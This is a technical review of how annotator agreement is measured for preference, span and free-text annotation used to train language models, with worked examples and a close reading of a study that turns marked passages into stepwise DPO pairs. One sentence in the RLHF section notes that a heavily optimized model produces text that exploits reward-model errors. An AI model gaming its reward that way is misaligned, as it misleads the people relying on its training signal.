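# Annotator disagreement and the reliability of fine-grained text annotation for language model training

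## What annotators produce and how their agreement is measured

Text annotation means attaching human judgments to text so that researchers can study the text or train software on it. Linguists have annotated text for decades, for example by tagging parts of speech or the names of people and places. Developers of large language models (programs that write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or word fragment) now employ annotators to judge the models' answers, so that further training can make good answers more likely. The standard task has been to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Increasingly, developers also ask annotators to mark the passages they find good or bad and to write down why.

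Annotators who work independently often mark different passages. Models trained on these marks can still improve, and how much the disagreement matters depends on why the annotators disagree. An annotator may have overlooked a fault that she would accept if somebody pointed it out. This is an omission, and her later acceptance is an endorsement. If she misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button, her mark is an annotation error. If two annotators both have good reasons for different labels, the difference is label variation.

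Inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which independent annotators produce the same annotation for the same text, combines all of these in one figure. A high figure does not show that the annotators are right. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that people who follow oversimplified or biased guidelines can agree very well with one another, while low agreement can come from ambiguous text.

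### Preferences, spans and reasons as training data

The simplest product is a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one the annotator judged better. To learn from many such pairs, developers need a rule that connects a hidden quality score to a visible choice. They nearly always use the formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If responses $a$ and $b$ have scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, then

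$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

The probability of choosing one response over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, both responses are equally likely to be chosen. The higher-scoring response is chosen 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2.

A reward model is trained on human judgments to score responses. For each pair of responses, training adjusts the model to make the recorded choice more probable, by lowering the loss $-\ln P(\text{recorded winner beats loser})$. Suppose the model already scores one response 2 points above the other. If the record has them in the same order, the loss is 0.13 and the model changes little. If somebody recorded the pair the wrong way round, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the scores strongly in the wrong direction. Honest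 disagreement among annotators has a milder effect. When 7 annotators in 10 prefer one response, the best-fitting gap in scores is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, which is a modest preference and a sensible one for the model to learn. But many datasets hold only one annotator's choice for each pair, so a developer can't tell a 7-to-3 split from a unanimous verdict from a single record.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Training also penalizes the language model for changing too much from its initial version, because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model optimized strongly enough will produce text that scores well by exploiting the reward model's errors.

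Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. It defines the score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ through the language model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the response under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets how close the model has to stay to that copy. Substituting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can apply directly to preference pairs. Training then raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against the frozen copy. Both methods treat the recorded preferences as correct, although some versions of the DPO loss allow for a known share of flipped pairs.

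A span is a continuous stretch of text that an annotator marks, with a start, an end and often a category such as "factual error". Unlike a preference between two whole responses, it shows which part of a response is good or bad. Developers can lower the reward for the tokens inside a bad span, train a second model to mark such spans, or have someone rewrite the marked passage and treat the text before and after the rewrite as a preference pair. Imprecise boundaries should harm some of these uses much more than others. If a span runs ten characters too far, a token-level penalty also falls on words that have nothing wrong with them, whereas a rewriter will probably see what the annotator meant.

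A written reason is a free-text explanation of a mark, a label or a preference. The formulas above don't apply to reasons, because a reason is neither a score nor a choice. Developers can still use reasons to train a model to write critiques, or give them to whoever rewrites the passage. Reasons also help reviewers find annotation errors. For example, a reviewer who reads "I thought lower was better" knows that the label beside it is a mistake.

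### Agreement on a fixed list of items

Measuring agreement is easiest when both annotators label the same list of items, as they do with preference pairs. Raw agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with the same label}}{\text{all items}}$$

The trouble is that people agree by luck. Two annotators who each call 90% of sentences faultless, picking at random, will agree on 82% of them ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$). Chance-corrected measures subtract this. For two annotators the usual one is Cohen's kappa:

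$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

where $p_{1c}$ is the share of items to which annotator 1 gives category $c$, and $p_{2c}$ the same for annotator 2. So $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept her own habits but dealt out labels without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative for anything worse.

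Kappa can fall to zero while annotators agree on almost everything. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preference only in situations that call for it, using pairs of situations in which the preference fits one and not the other. Two annotators independently checked 200 of these pairs, judging among other things whether each pair made a properly controlled comparison. One annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so raw agreement is 99.5%. Chance agreement is $1 \times 0.995 + 0 \times 0.005$, which is also 99.5%, so kappa is exactly 0.

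When one annotator gives every item the same label, observed and expected agreement are equal, because both are the share of items to which the second annotator gives that label. Kappa is therefore zero unless the second annotator also gives every item that label. On another question, whether the user's request was natural and answerable, one annotator rejected 3 of 400 situations and the other rejected 6, with no overlap. Raw agreement was 97.75%, chance agreement 97.77%, and kappa −0.010. On a question where both accepted all 400, kappa is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. By contrast, on the question of whether the preference applied, where by design about half the answers were yes, raw agreement of 99.25% gave a kappa of 0.985.

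I would be wrong to read the zero as a sign of careless work; with one disagreement in 200, nobody was careless.

The two annotators never rejected the same pair, so the figures don't show whether they would both recognise a bad one. Faults in model answers are often rare too, so the same problem arises wherever annotators look for them.

Other measures rest on other ideas of chance. Bennett's S, which James describes as one of the earliest corrections, assumes that random annotators would use all $k$ categories equally often:

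$$S = 1 - \frac{k(1-p_o)}{k-1}$$

On the 200 pairs it comes to 0.99. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but, for two categories, sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of items in one category. This value is close to zero when nearly every item falls in the same category, and AC1 on the same pairs is about 0.995. One disagreement in 200 therefore yields 0, 0.99 or 0.995, depending on how chance agreement is estimated. Reporting the raw counts next to the coefficient clears up most of the confusion.

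With more than two annotators, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa. For each item they compute the share of annotator pairs who agree,

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)$$

where $n$ is the number of annotators and $n_{ic}$ the number who put item $i$ in category $c$. If two annotators of three see a fault, one pair in three agrees and $P_i$ is 1/3. The average of $P_i$ over all items takes the place of $p_o$, and chance agreement comes from the category shares of all annotators together.

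Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole pool regardless of item. For plain categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. For two annotators with plain categories and no missing labels, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not quite equivalent, as James calls it, because alpha pools the two annotators' labels before calculating chance agreement, while kappa uses each annotator's label frequencies separately. The results can differ visibly on small samples.

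*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. James notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted and that the agreement measures for spans have no comparable standard scale.

### Agreement on spans

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compares people with language models at span annotation. It represents each annotation as a start, an end, a category and an optional reason. The paper also states that kappa does not fit this task because it needs a fixed list of units that both annotators label, whereas with free spans each annotator decides how many spans there are and where they lie.

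A sensible way to get a fixed list of items is to cut the text into characters or sentences and record whether the annotator marked each one. Kappa then works, but it describes units that no annotator chose. Treating every possible span as an item works less well. A text of 100 characters contains 5,050 possible spans. If one annotator marks one span and the other marks two different ones, they agree on the 5,047 that neither marked. Raw agreement is then 99.9%, but kappa is practically zero, even if one of the second annotator's spans differs from the first annotator's by a single character.

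In a hypothetical example, annotators A and B mark faults in a 100-character answer made up of five 20-character sentences. A marks characters 11–30, and B marks characters 21–30 and 61–70. They agree at the level of the whole answer because both think it has a fault.

The strictest comparison is exact match. James describes the usual method: treat one annotator's spans as predictions and the other's as the correct set, then compute precision (the share of predicted spans that are correct) and recall (the share of correct spans that the predictions include). F1 combines them:

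$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Swapping the annotators' roles swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. None of A's spans has the same start and end as any of B's, so exact-match F1 is 0. It would still be 0 if B had marked 11–29, leaving out only a full stop.

The most lenient comparison counts a span as matched if it overlaps any of the other annotator's spans. A's only span overlaps one of B's two, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. Under this measure, an annotator who marked the entire answer as a single span would get an F1 of 1 against any annotator who marked at least one span.

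Character F1 lies between these. Each annotator marked 20 characters and they share 10, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. Kasner and colleagues use a variant that computes the overlapping share of each span and then averages over spans, so long and short spans count equally. It also gives 0.50 here. They report a hard version, which counts an overlap only if the categories match, and a soft version, which ignores categories. If A had called her passage a factual error and B had called his a matter of style, the soft score would still be 0.50, but the hard score would be 0.

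For kappa on characters, 10 characters carry both annotators' marks and 70 carry neither's, so raw agreement is 80%. Chance agreement is $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$, and kappa is $0.12/0.32 = 0.375$. On sentences, A has marked sentences 1 and 2, and B sentences 2 and 4. They agree on sentences 2, 3 and 5, which is 60%. Chance agreement is 52%, so kappa is 0.17. (Alpha on the same five sentences is 0.25, an instance of the small-sample difference from kappa.)

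| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Whole answer has a fault | both say yes |
| Any-overlap F1 | 0.67 |
| Sentence-level raw agreement | 60% |
| Character F1 | 0.50 |
| Character-level kappa | 0.375 |
| Sentence-level kappa | 0.17 |
| Exact-match F1 | 0 |

Measuring agreement over coarser units does not always give a higher score. Kappa is lower for sentences than for characters here because A's span crosses a sentence boundary. She marked ten characters in sentence 1, so the whole sentence counts as a disagreement.

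Character kappa also depends on how much unmarked text surrounds the spans. If the same marks were in an answer of 1,000 characters, kappa would rise from 0.375 to 0.49. As the text grows, kappa approaches 0.50, the character F1. This is a decent argument for using F1 when faults are sparse, since F1 ignores text that neither annotator marked.

However, F1 does not correct for chance agreement. Two annotators who each mark 20 characters at random in a text of 100 will share 4 on average, for an average F1 of 0.2. If each marked 80, the average would be 0.8. The F1 scores of two projects are therefore not directly comparable if annotators in one marked far more text. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) relates chance agreement to the size of the search space and to the number and length of the marked segments. It also works out where random segments are likely to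 fall, for instance when four segments of lengths 1, 5, 10 and 15 share a sequence of length 100.

Near misses are a further weakness of overlap measures. Two spans that sit side by side without touching score the same as two at opposite ends of the answer. The gamma measure deals with this in steps. An algorithm first pairs up the two annotators' spans, allowing some to stay unpaired at a cost, and searches for the pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost of a pair grows with the difference in position and the difference in category. The average cost of the best pairing is the disorder. The last step compares it with the disorder that randomly placed annotations would show:

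$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disorder}}{\text{expected disorder}}$$

In the example, the natural pairing matches A's span 11–30 with B's span 21–30. The penalty is small because only the starts differ. The span 61–70 has no match and receives the full penalty for an unpaired span. Gamma is 1 for identical annotations and has no lower limit. Its value depends on the method used to generate the random annotations and on the relative weights of position and category, so a gamma reported without those settings is hard to interpret.

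Sometimes an annotation is best treated as a set, such as the sentences that contain a fault. The Jaccard index divides the number of members two sets share by the number of members in either set. If annotator A marks sentences {1, 2} and annotator B marks {2, 4}, they share one of three, which gives 0.33. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, proposed a distance that multiplies the Jaccard index by a weight and subtracts the product from 1. The weight is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap without either containing the other, and 0 if they share nothing. The distance between A and B is therefore $1 - 0.33 \times 0.33$, or 0.89. If B had marked only sentence 2, it would be $1 - 0.5 \times 0.67$, or 0.67. The more lenient treatment of subsets suits omissions, where one annotator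 marked everything the other did and one thing more. A researcher can use the MASI distance in alpha in place of the 0-or-1 distance.

In the PairPref check, annotators also selected every acceptable reply out of four, and their measured agreement depended on whether their choices were compared as whole sets or as single decisions. They agreed on 87.7% of the 1,580 separate yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.728, but chose exactly the same set in 62.0% of situations. The mean Jaccard index between their sets was 0.771.

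To calculate that last figure, Lu and colleagues had to decide how to treat empty sets, because the Jaccard index is zero divided by zero when both annotators select nothing. They counted such cases as full agreement. Empty sets matter more when annotators mark faults, because a text with no marks may be correct. F1 gives no credit when both annotators correctly leave a text unmarked, and gamma is undefined if either annotator marks nothing, so researchers have to drop those texts. Kasner and colleagues add a separate score for these texts, $1/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the number of spans from whichever annotator marked something. The score is 1 if both marked nothing, 0.5 if one of them marked a single span and 0.25 if one marked three. It seems wise to keep this score separate from the others. If 90 of 100 answers are faultless and both annotators leave those 90 blank, an average that counts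 them as perfect agreement cannot fall below 0.9, however badly the annotators disagree about the other ten.

### Agreement on written reasons

Written reasons have no categories to count, and exact match is useless because two annotators almost never write the same sentence. Alpha still applies in principle, because its formula only requires a distance between two annotations. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) sets out the method. $D_o$ is the average distance between annotations of the same item. $D_e$ is calculated from the distances between annotations of different items, on the assumption that a text about a different item approximates a random one.

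The value of alpha then depends on the distance. An edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, puts "The date is wrong" close to "The date is right", which means the opposite, and far from "It puts the treaty ten years too late", which may describe the same fault. Braylan and colleagues computed alpha with different distances on the same 2,490 crowdsourced translations of 250 Japanese sentences into English. Alpha was 0.28 with an edit distance. It was 0.18 and 0.17 with BLEU and GLEU, two scores based on shared word sequences, and 0.45 with BERTScore, which compares words through a language model's representation of their meaning. All four values are far below 0.667, which Krippendorff gave as the lowest conceivable limit for acceptable data, though he did not have translations in mind.

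Spans show the same effect. When annotators marked names in a set of news articles, alpha was 0.33 if both boundaries and category had to match, and 0.41 if overlapping spans received partial credit and category was ignored. A distance based only on the number of names each annotator marked, not their positions, gave 0.39, which is higher than the strict comparison.

Braylan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to alpha comparing only mean distances. They construct two datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33. In one, the within-item and between-item distances are widely spread and overlap heavily. In the other, they form two narrow, separate clusters, so almost any two annotations of the same item are closer than would be expected by chance. Their alternative measure, sigma, is the share of within-item distances that fall below the 5th percentile of between-item distances. It is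 0.26 for the first dataset and 0.98 for the second. To choose a distance measure, they recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which tests whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution, and prefer the measure that separates within-item from between-item distances most clearly. For the translations, this method ranks BERTScore first and edit distance last, in line with earlier research on translation quality, whereas alpha ranks edit distance above BLEU and GLEU. Sigma for the translations is 0.90 with BERTScore.

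That is easier to interpret than an alpha of 0.45, but it is a weak test. Braylan and colleagues treat sigma as a lower bound on how much of the data differs from chance, not as proof that the data are fit for use. The baseline is especially easy to beat for written reasons. Two annotators who comment on the same answer about a treaty will both mention the treaty, so their comments will look closer to each other than to comments on a recipe, even if one objects to the date and the other to the tone. A stricter baseline would draw the random reasons from other comments on the same answer or topic.

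## Marking liked and disliked passages to build preference pairs

In a study from December 2025, CH-Wang, Svegliato, Appel and Eisner had four annotators mark what they liked and disliked in a language model's answers. The annotators almost never marked exactly the same passages. Yet people preferred answers from a model trained on edits to the marked passages over answers from one trained on the annotators' choices between whole responses.

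### From a mark to a preference pair

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, wrote the answers. For each query it received a document to draw on, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents were Wikipedia articles, Yelp reviews, news stories and scientific papers. GPT-4.1 wrote the queries, which were meant to be demanding and open-ended. One sample query was a request for a staff training programme inspired by a restaurant review. Such a request has no single correct answer, so annotators can easily object to different things.

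Annotators tick their reasons on a list developed in a pilot study. It has 19 reasons for disliking a passage, such as a factual error or a claim credited to the wrong source, and 20 for liking one, such as a useful fact or an important caveat. An "other" box takes free text. Several options overlap. A padded sentence could reasonably be marked as too wordy, as repetitive or as adding nothing useful, so two annotators can have the same objection and tick different boxes.

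In the main study, annotators skimmed the document and read two responses side by side, imagining that they had asked the query themselves. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each one, and then chose the better response. Highlights could overlap, because an annotator may like a passage's content but dislike its style. The annotated set contained 277 responses with 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones, an average of about 4.7 dislikes and 0.5 likes per response.

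The same Llama model then revised each response, using a prompt that contained the query, the document, the marked response and the annotator's reasons. It edited one disliked span at a time, from left to right, and wrote out the whole response again after each edit. (A note beside the published prompt describes the numbering of the disliked spans as randomized, so the order may not have been left to right in every version.) With three disliked spans, the original $a^0$ leads to $a^1$, $a^2$ and $a^3$. Each neighbouring pair becomes a preference pair, with the later version recorded as better. Liked spans produce no pairs of their own. A simpler method, a full rewrite, skips the intermediate versions and uses one pair, $a^0$ against $a^3$.

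The two methods use the same edits but don't train the model in the same way. Let $d_i$ be the gap in DPO score between version $i+1$ and version $i$. The gap between the last version and the first is the sum of these, so for $n$ edits the losses are

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\ln \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} d_i\Big), \qquad L_{\text{steps}} = -\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \ln \sigma(d_i), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

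Suppose there are five edits, and the model has learned to favour the first by 4 points but is indifferent to the other four. The full-rewrite loss is only 0.02, so further training would barely change the model. The stepwise loss is 2.79, nearly all of it from the four edits that the model has not learned. If the model favoured each edit by 0.8 points instead, the full-rewrite loss would still be 0.02, but the stepwise loss would fall to 1.86. Stepwise pairs therefore make the model learn each edit, even when one conspicuous improvement would be enough to lower the full-rewrite loss.

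A small edit also limits what the model can learn from a pair. A language model computes the probability of a response token by token, each given the text before it. Both versions are identical up to the edit, so the token probabilities for that part cancel in the comparison. The text after the edit may also be identical, but it follows different words, so its probabilities cancel only approximately. *StageWell* (2026), a Chinese corpus of support conversations based on positive psychology, similarly uses a rewriting prompt that restricts each repair to one designated fault, because a free rewrite could mix the intended correction with changes in tone, detail and length.

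Exact boundaries matter little here because a model rewrites each marked passage. They should matter more for a method such as *Text2Grad*, which matches phrases in a written critique to token spans and converts the matches into rewards for those tokens.

Overlooked passages also do little harm to a stepwise pair. If an annotator misses a wrong date in the third paragraph, the date appears in both versions, so the developer loses a possible training example but the pair contains no false information about the date. An A/B choice is more vulnerable to oversights, because an annotator who misses a serious error may prefer the response that contains it.

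### Would the annotators have endorsed each other's marks?

CH-Wang and colleagues measured agreement on 100 items that the annotators shared. Fleiss' kappa was 0.47 for the A/B choice. If ties were rare and each side won about half the time, two annotators picked the same response in roughly 73% of cases. Agreement on exact spans and on the reasons attached to them was negligible.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to omission, meaning that annotators left some passages they liked or disliked unmarked. The study did not test this explanation, since nobody showed the annotators each other's marks. But the instructions make it plausible, because they set no target for the number of spans and suggested that annotators imagine directing another person's attention to what they liked or disliked. An annotator who follows that advice may well stop marking once she has made her point.

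A simple illustration shows how far omission alone could lower agreement. Suppose a response has $K$ real faults, and each annotator marks $m$ of them at random, always with the same boundaries. Any fault that the first annotator marked has a probability of $m/K$ of being among the second annotator's marks. Precision and recall therefore both average $m/K$, and so does F1:

$$E[F_1] = \frac{m}{K}$$

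With the study's average of 4.7 marks, expected F1 is 0.47 if there are 10 faults and 0.16 if there are 30, even though in both cases each annotator would accept every mark the other made.

But omission alone can't explain the negligible agreement, because a response would need 94 faults to bring F1 down to 0.05. Annotators must also differ in where they start and end their highlights. If two annotators who notice the same fault highlight exactly the same characters only one time in five, the expected exact-match F1 falls to 0.09 with 10 faults and 0.03 with 30. Those values are much closer to the reported result, and the number of faults is believable.

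Random marking is also a generous assumption, because people notice some faults more readily than others. Suppose that 3 of 30 faults are glaring, and that each annotator marks each glaring fault with a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 27 with a probability of 0.074. Each annotator still makes 4.7 marks on average, but expected F1 is now about 0.55. So if the responses had contained a few faults that nearly everyone noticed, agreement on location should have been substantial once boundaries were ignored. Comparing the results with an overlap measure would help to distinguish these possibilities.

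Omission can also explain why the annotators agreed so much better on the overall choice. Suppose one response has 10 faults and another has 20, and each annotator independently has a 30% chance of noticing any given fault. On average, each annotator marks 30% of the faults that the other marks. If each prefers the response in which she noticed fewer faults, and chooses at random when the counts are equal, they still pick the same response 79% of the time, because both are likely to notice more faults in the response that has more.

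Another serious possibility is that the annotators wanted different things. The taxonomy allows for this, since its reasons for disliking a passage include disagreeing with it and finding its tone different from what the annotator expected. Because annotators played the part of the person asking, one might want a short practical plan and the other a careful analysis. Their marks would then differ through label variation, and F1 would be the same as under omission.

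Evidence from essay feedback partly supports the omission reading. In *FOXGLOVE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), two writing instructors commented independently on each of 69 school essays, each attaching about four comments per essay to particular sentences. Only 17.0% of the possible pairs of comments, one from each instructor, overlapped, but this understates their agreement. Two instructors with four comments each have 16 possible pairs, and only 4 would match if they chose the same four separate passages. About half of the overlapping pairs covered exactly the same sentences, which implies an exact-match F1 of roughly 0.36, or less if some instructors attached several comments to one passage.

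Most comments therefore had no exact counterpart, but they could still be good comments. Two other instructors, who did not know who had written each comment, rated the sentence-level comments from a sample of five essays. They gave the human comments an average of 3.71 out of 5 for accurate content and 4.19 for accurate position. The raters agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.36) and the sample is small, so I would treat this as suggestive. The instructors who wrote the comments could also mark only whole sentences, which removes most of the boundary problem that affects freely drawn spans.

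The direct test is to show annotators each other's marks and ask which ones they accept. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this with 1,933 labels and their explanations in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. In translation, *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) offers evidence that raters who review existing marks find errors they missed at first. For the responses in CH-Wang's study, a good test would include invented marks on passages that nobody disliked, since people may accept a complaint simply because it sounds reasonable. The acceptance rate for invented marks would show how often that happens. Some researchers instead ask annotators to mark coarser units, as in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, where the feedback can identify a false sentence or an irrelevant part of one.

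### What training on the marks achieved

CH-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on each kind of preference pair, with a DPO $\beta$ of 0.1. People then compared the trained models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. It is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

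A gap of about 174 Elo points equals a gap of 1 on the scale used earlier.

| Training pairs | Elo, judged by people | Expected win rate against A/B training |
|---|---|---|
| A/B choices | 1465 | 50% |
| Full rewrites | 1612 | 70% |
| Stepwise edits | 1634 | 73% |
| Stepwise edits, cut to equal number | 1620 | 71% |

To obtain 95% confidence intervals, the researchers drew 1,000 new sets of prompts at random with replacement from the original set and recalculated the ratings each time. They resampled whole prompts because judgments on the same prompt are not independent. A difference is significant at the 5% level if its interval excludes zero.

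CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that stepwise edits outperform both A/B choices and full rewrites, but the evidence in the table is much stronger for the first comparison. All three kinds of rewrite beat A/B choices by around 150 Elo points or more, and fewer than 20 independent comparisons would normally be enough to distinguish a 73% win rate from an even contest. Stepwise edits lead full rewrites by only 22 points, a win rate of 53%, which would take nearly 1,000 independent comparisons to establish. When the number of pairs is equal, the lead shrinks to 8 points, a win rate of 51%, which would take about 7,000. These counts are approximate because an Elo fit also uses indirect comparisons through the other models.

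The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Resampling prompts shows how the ratings might change with other prompts, but it treats the trained models as fixed. Training again on the same pairs in a different order would give a slightly different model. With only a few hundred annotated responses, the difference in their ratings could plausibly be as large as 22 Elo points.

Annotation time hardly affects the comparison. The study's figures are 455 and 419 seconds, a difference of less than 10%. The small gap makes sense because an annotator has to read a long response carefully before she can either mark or rank it.

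I think the reduced set of stepwise edits gives the most informative result about disagreement. It keeps one pair per response, which is only about a fifth of the marks. Discarding the rest resembles severe omission, and it lowered the rating by just 14 points. CH-Wang and colleagues infer that marking a single span per response may work well, which would save much effort. That isn't quite what they tested, because their annotators had marked everything they wanted to before the researchers reduced the set, and an annotator allowed to mark only one passage will probably choose the worst.

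Annotators' omissions are also less random than a computer's deletions. The instructions told annotators to skim the source document, and someone who has only skimmed it will notice a wordy sentence more easily than a claim that misrepresents it. If all four annotators overlook the same kind of fault, the model gets no training on it, however many responses they mark.

### How a mistaken mark spreads

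Marking a passage by mistake does more damage than failing to mark one. Suppose an annotator misreads a correct sentence and marks it as factually wrong. The rewriter, told to fix the sentence, may replace it with a false one, and the false version enters the training data as the better response.

For illustration, assume that 20% of marks are mistaken, that the mistakes are independent, and that each mistaken mark leads to an edit that makes the response worse. About 20% of stepwise pairs are then the wrong way round. For a full rewrite with five equally important edits, the whole pair is wrong only if at least three edits are mistaken:

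$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.058$$

The flip rate is about 6%. In a set the size of CH-Wang's, this would mean around 260 wrong pairs among 1,303 stepwise edits, but only 16 among 277 full rewrites.

Full rewrites still contain the errors. If each edit independently has a 20% chance of being mistaken, a five-edit rewrite has a $1-0.8^5$, or 67%, chance of containing at least one mistaken edit. In most of these rewrites the good edits outnumber the bad ones, so the pair as a whole is correct, but training on it still raises the probability of the bad edits. Stepwise pairs keep each bad edit separate, so the model can learn the majority view from similar passages, much as it can from a split vote, as long as the mistakes are scattered.

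The advantage in flip rate also depends on mistakes being independent. An annotator who misunderstood the query may mark five good passages in one response and none in the next. If all the mistakes came in such groups, 20% of full rewrites would be wrong too. The same is true if one edit matters far more than the other four, because that edit alone then determines whether the pair is right. However, many mistaken marks will lead to a harmless paraphrase, which wastes a training example but doesn't teach the model anything false.

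### How much of the gain came from the marks

The comparison with A/B choices changes both the kind of annotation and how the responses were produced. The A/B pairs consist of two responses that the model wrote unaided, while the other pairs contain a revised response. Rewriting might improve most responses regardless of what annotators marked. Researchers could test this by moving each mark, with its reasons, to a random passage in the same response, repeating the rewriting and training, and measuring how much of the improvement disappeared. CH-Wang and colleagues did not run this control.

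The nearest substitute comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They inserted faults, such as a swapped entity or a missing essential detail, into good answers to 500 difficult questions. A model then revised each answer twice, once with feedback explaining how to fix the fault and once without feedback. Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as CH-Wang's model, fixed 77.9% of the faults with feedback and 42.7% without (one of their tables gives 80.8% and 49.2%). Revision without feedback therefore fixed many of the faults, but specific feedback raised the rate by more than 30 percentage points in both sets of figures.

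Ticked reasons are usually less specific than that. "It states something that's factually wrong" identifies a problem but doesn't supply the right fact. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues pointed out the problem without the solution, the 8B model fixed 66% of the faults, and when they told it only that something was wrong, it fixed 60%. If those rates carried over, about a third of the edits in a chain would leave the fault in place. They probably don't carry over exactly, because a highlighted span narrows the search, and cutting a wordy sentence is easier than finding a reversed condition in code.

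CH-Wang's study records the later version in each pair as better on the assumption that the edit worked, but people did not check each rewrite. In one published example, the original response infers from a restaurant review that the customer wanted more generous toppings on her nachos. The revision adds that good coverage makes each chip more enjoyable and that a poor ratio can make the dish unsatisfying. Readers will disagree about whether this addition makes the response fuller or pads it.

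Length may also have helped in the evaluation. In the essay study, raters scored language models' comments 1.85 points higher than human comments for specificity, but the model comments were more than twice as long, and the gap fell to 0.45 when Liu and colleagues adjusted for length. CH-Wang's rewriting prompt specifies edits of roughly the original length, which should limit the problem but doesn't rule it out. Comparing answer lengths across the trained models, or adjusting the Elo ratings for length, would show whether length affected the results.

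The rewrites are hard to check automatically. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, and asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It picked the fixed one 80.9% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written both, but only 54.6% of the time when the more capable Gemini 3 Flash had. It did better when given the feedback and asked only whether the revision had dealt with it, agreeing with human verdicts on the inserted faults with a kappa of 0.81. On complaints from real conversations, however, kappa was only 0.24, so developers would still need people to check a sample.

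CH-Wang and colleagues trained only the 8B model, and stronger models may gain less. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the inserted faults without feedback and 95.6% with it, a gain of 9 points, while Qwen3-8B gained more than 30. The two models' gains were closer on complaints from real users, where feedback raised the repair rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen, although the low kappa makes these figures less certain. Neither test involved training, but the results suggest that annotators working with a strong model should focus on faults it can't find alone, which may also be the ones other annotators are most likely to miss.

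## Marking errors in generated text: exact boundaries or whole sentences

When a model rewrites a marked passage, the exact boundaries of the mark hardly matter. But a reward model that scores parts of an answer needs a label for each part, so someone has to decide how long the parts are. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), is a useful early example because the researchers measured annotator agreement first and used it to choose the parts.

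### Rewards for sentences and sub-sentences

Their dataset, QA-Feedback, consists of answers to ambiguous factual questions. T5-large, a small model by today's standards, generated the answers using Wikipedia passages. Fifteen crowdworkers marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text with false or unverifiable facts. They also judged whether each answer left out information in the passages. Their instructions were to keep each span as short as possible and limit it to one piece of information.

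Two workers annotated each of 300 answers, and they seldom chose the same boundaries. Wu and colleagues then split the answers into sentences, and the sentences into sub-sentences at every comma and semicolon. The workers agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained any irrelevance, repetition or incoherence 83% of the time, on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, and on the completeness of an answer 85% of the time. So the researchers trained three reward models, one to score sub-sentences for relevance, one to score sentences for factual accuracy, and one to score whole answers for completeness.

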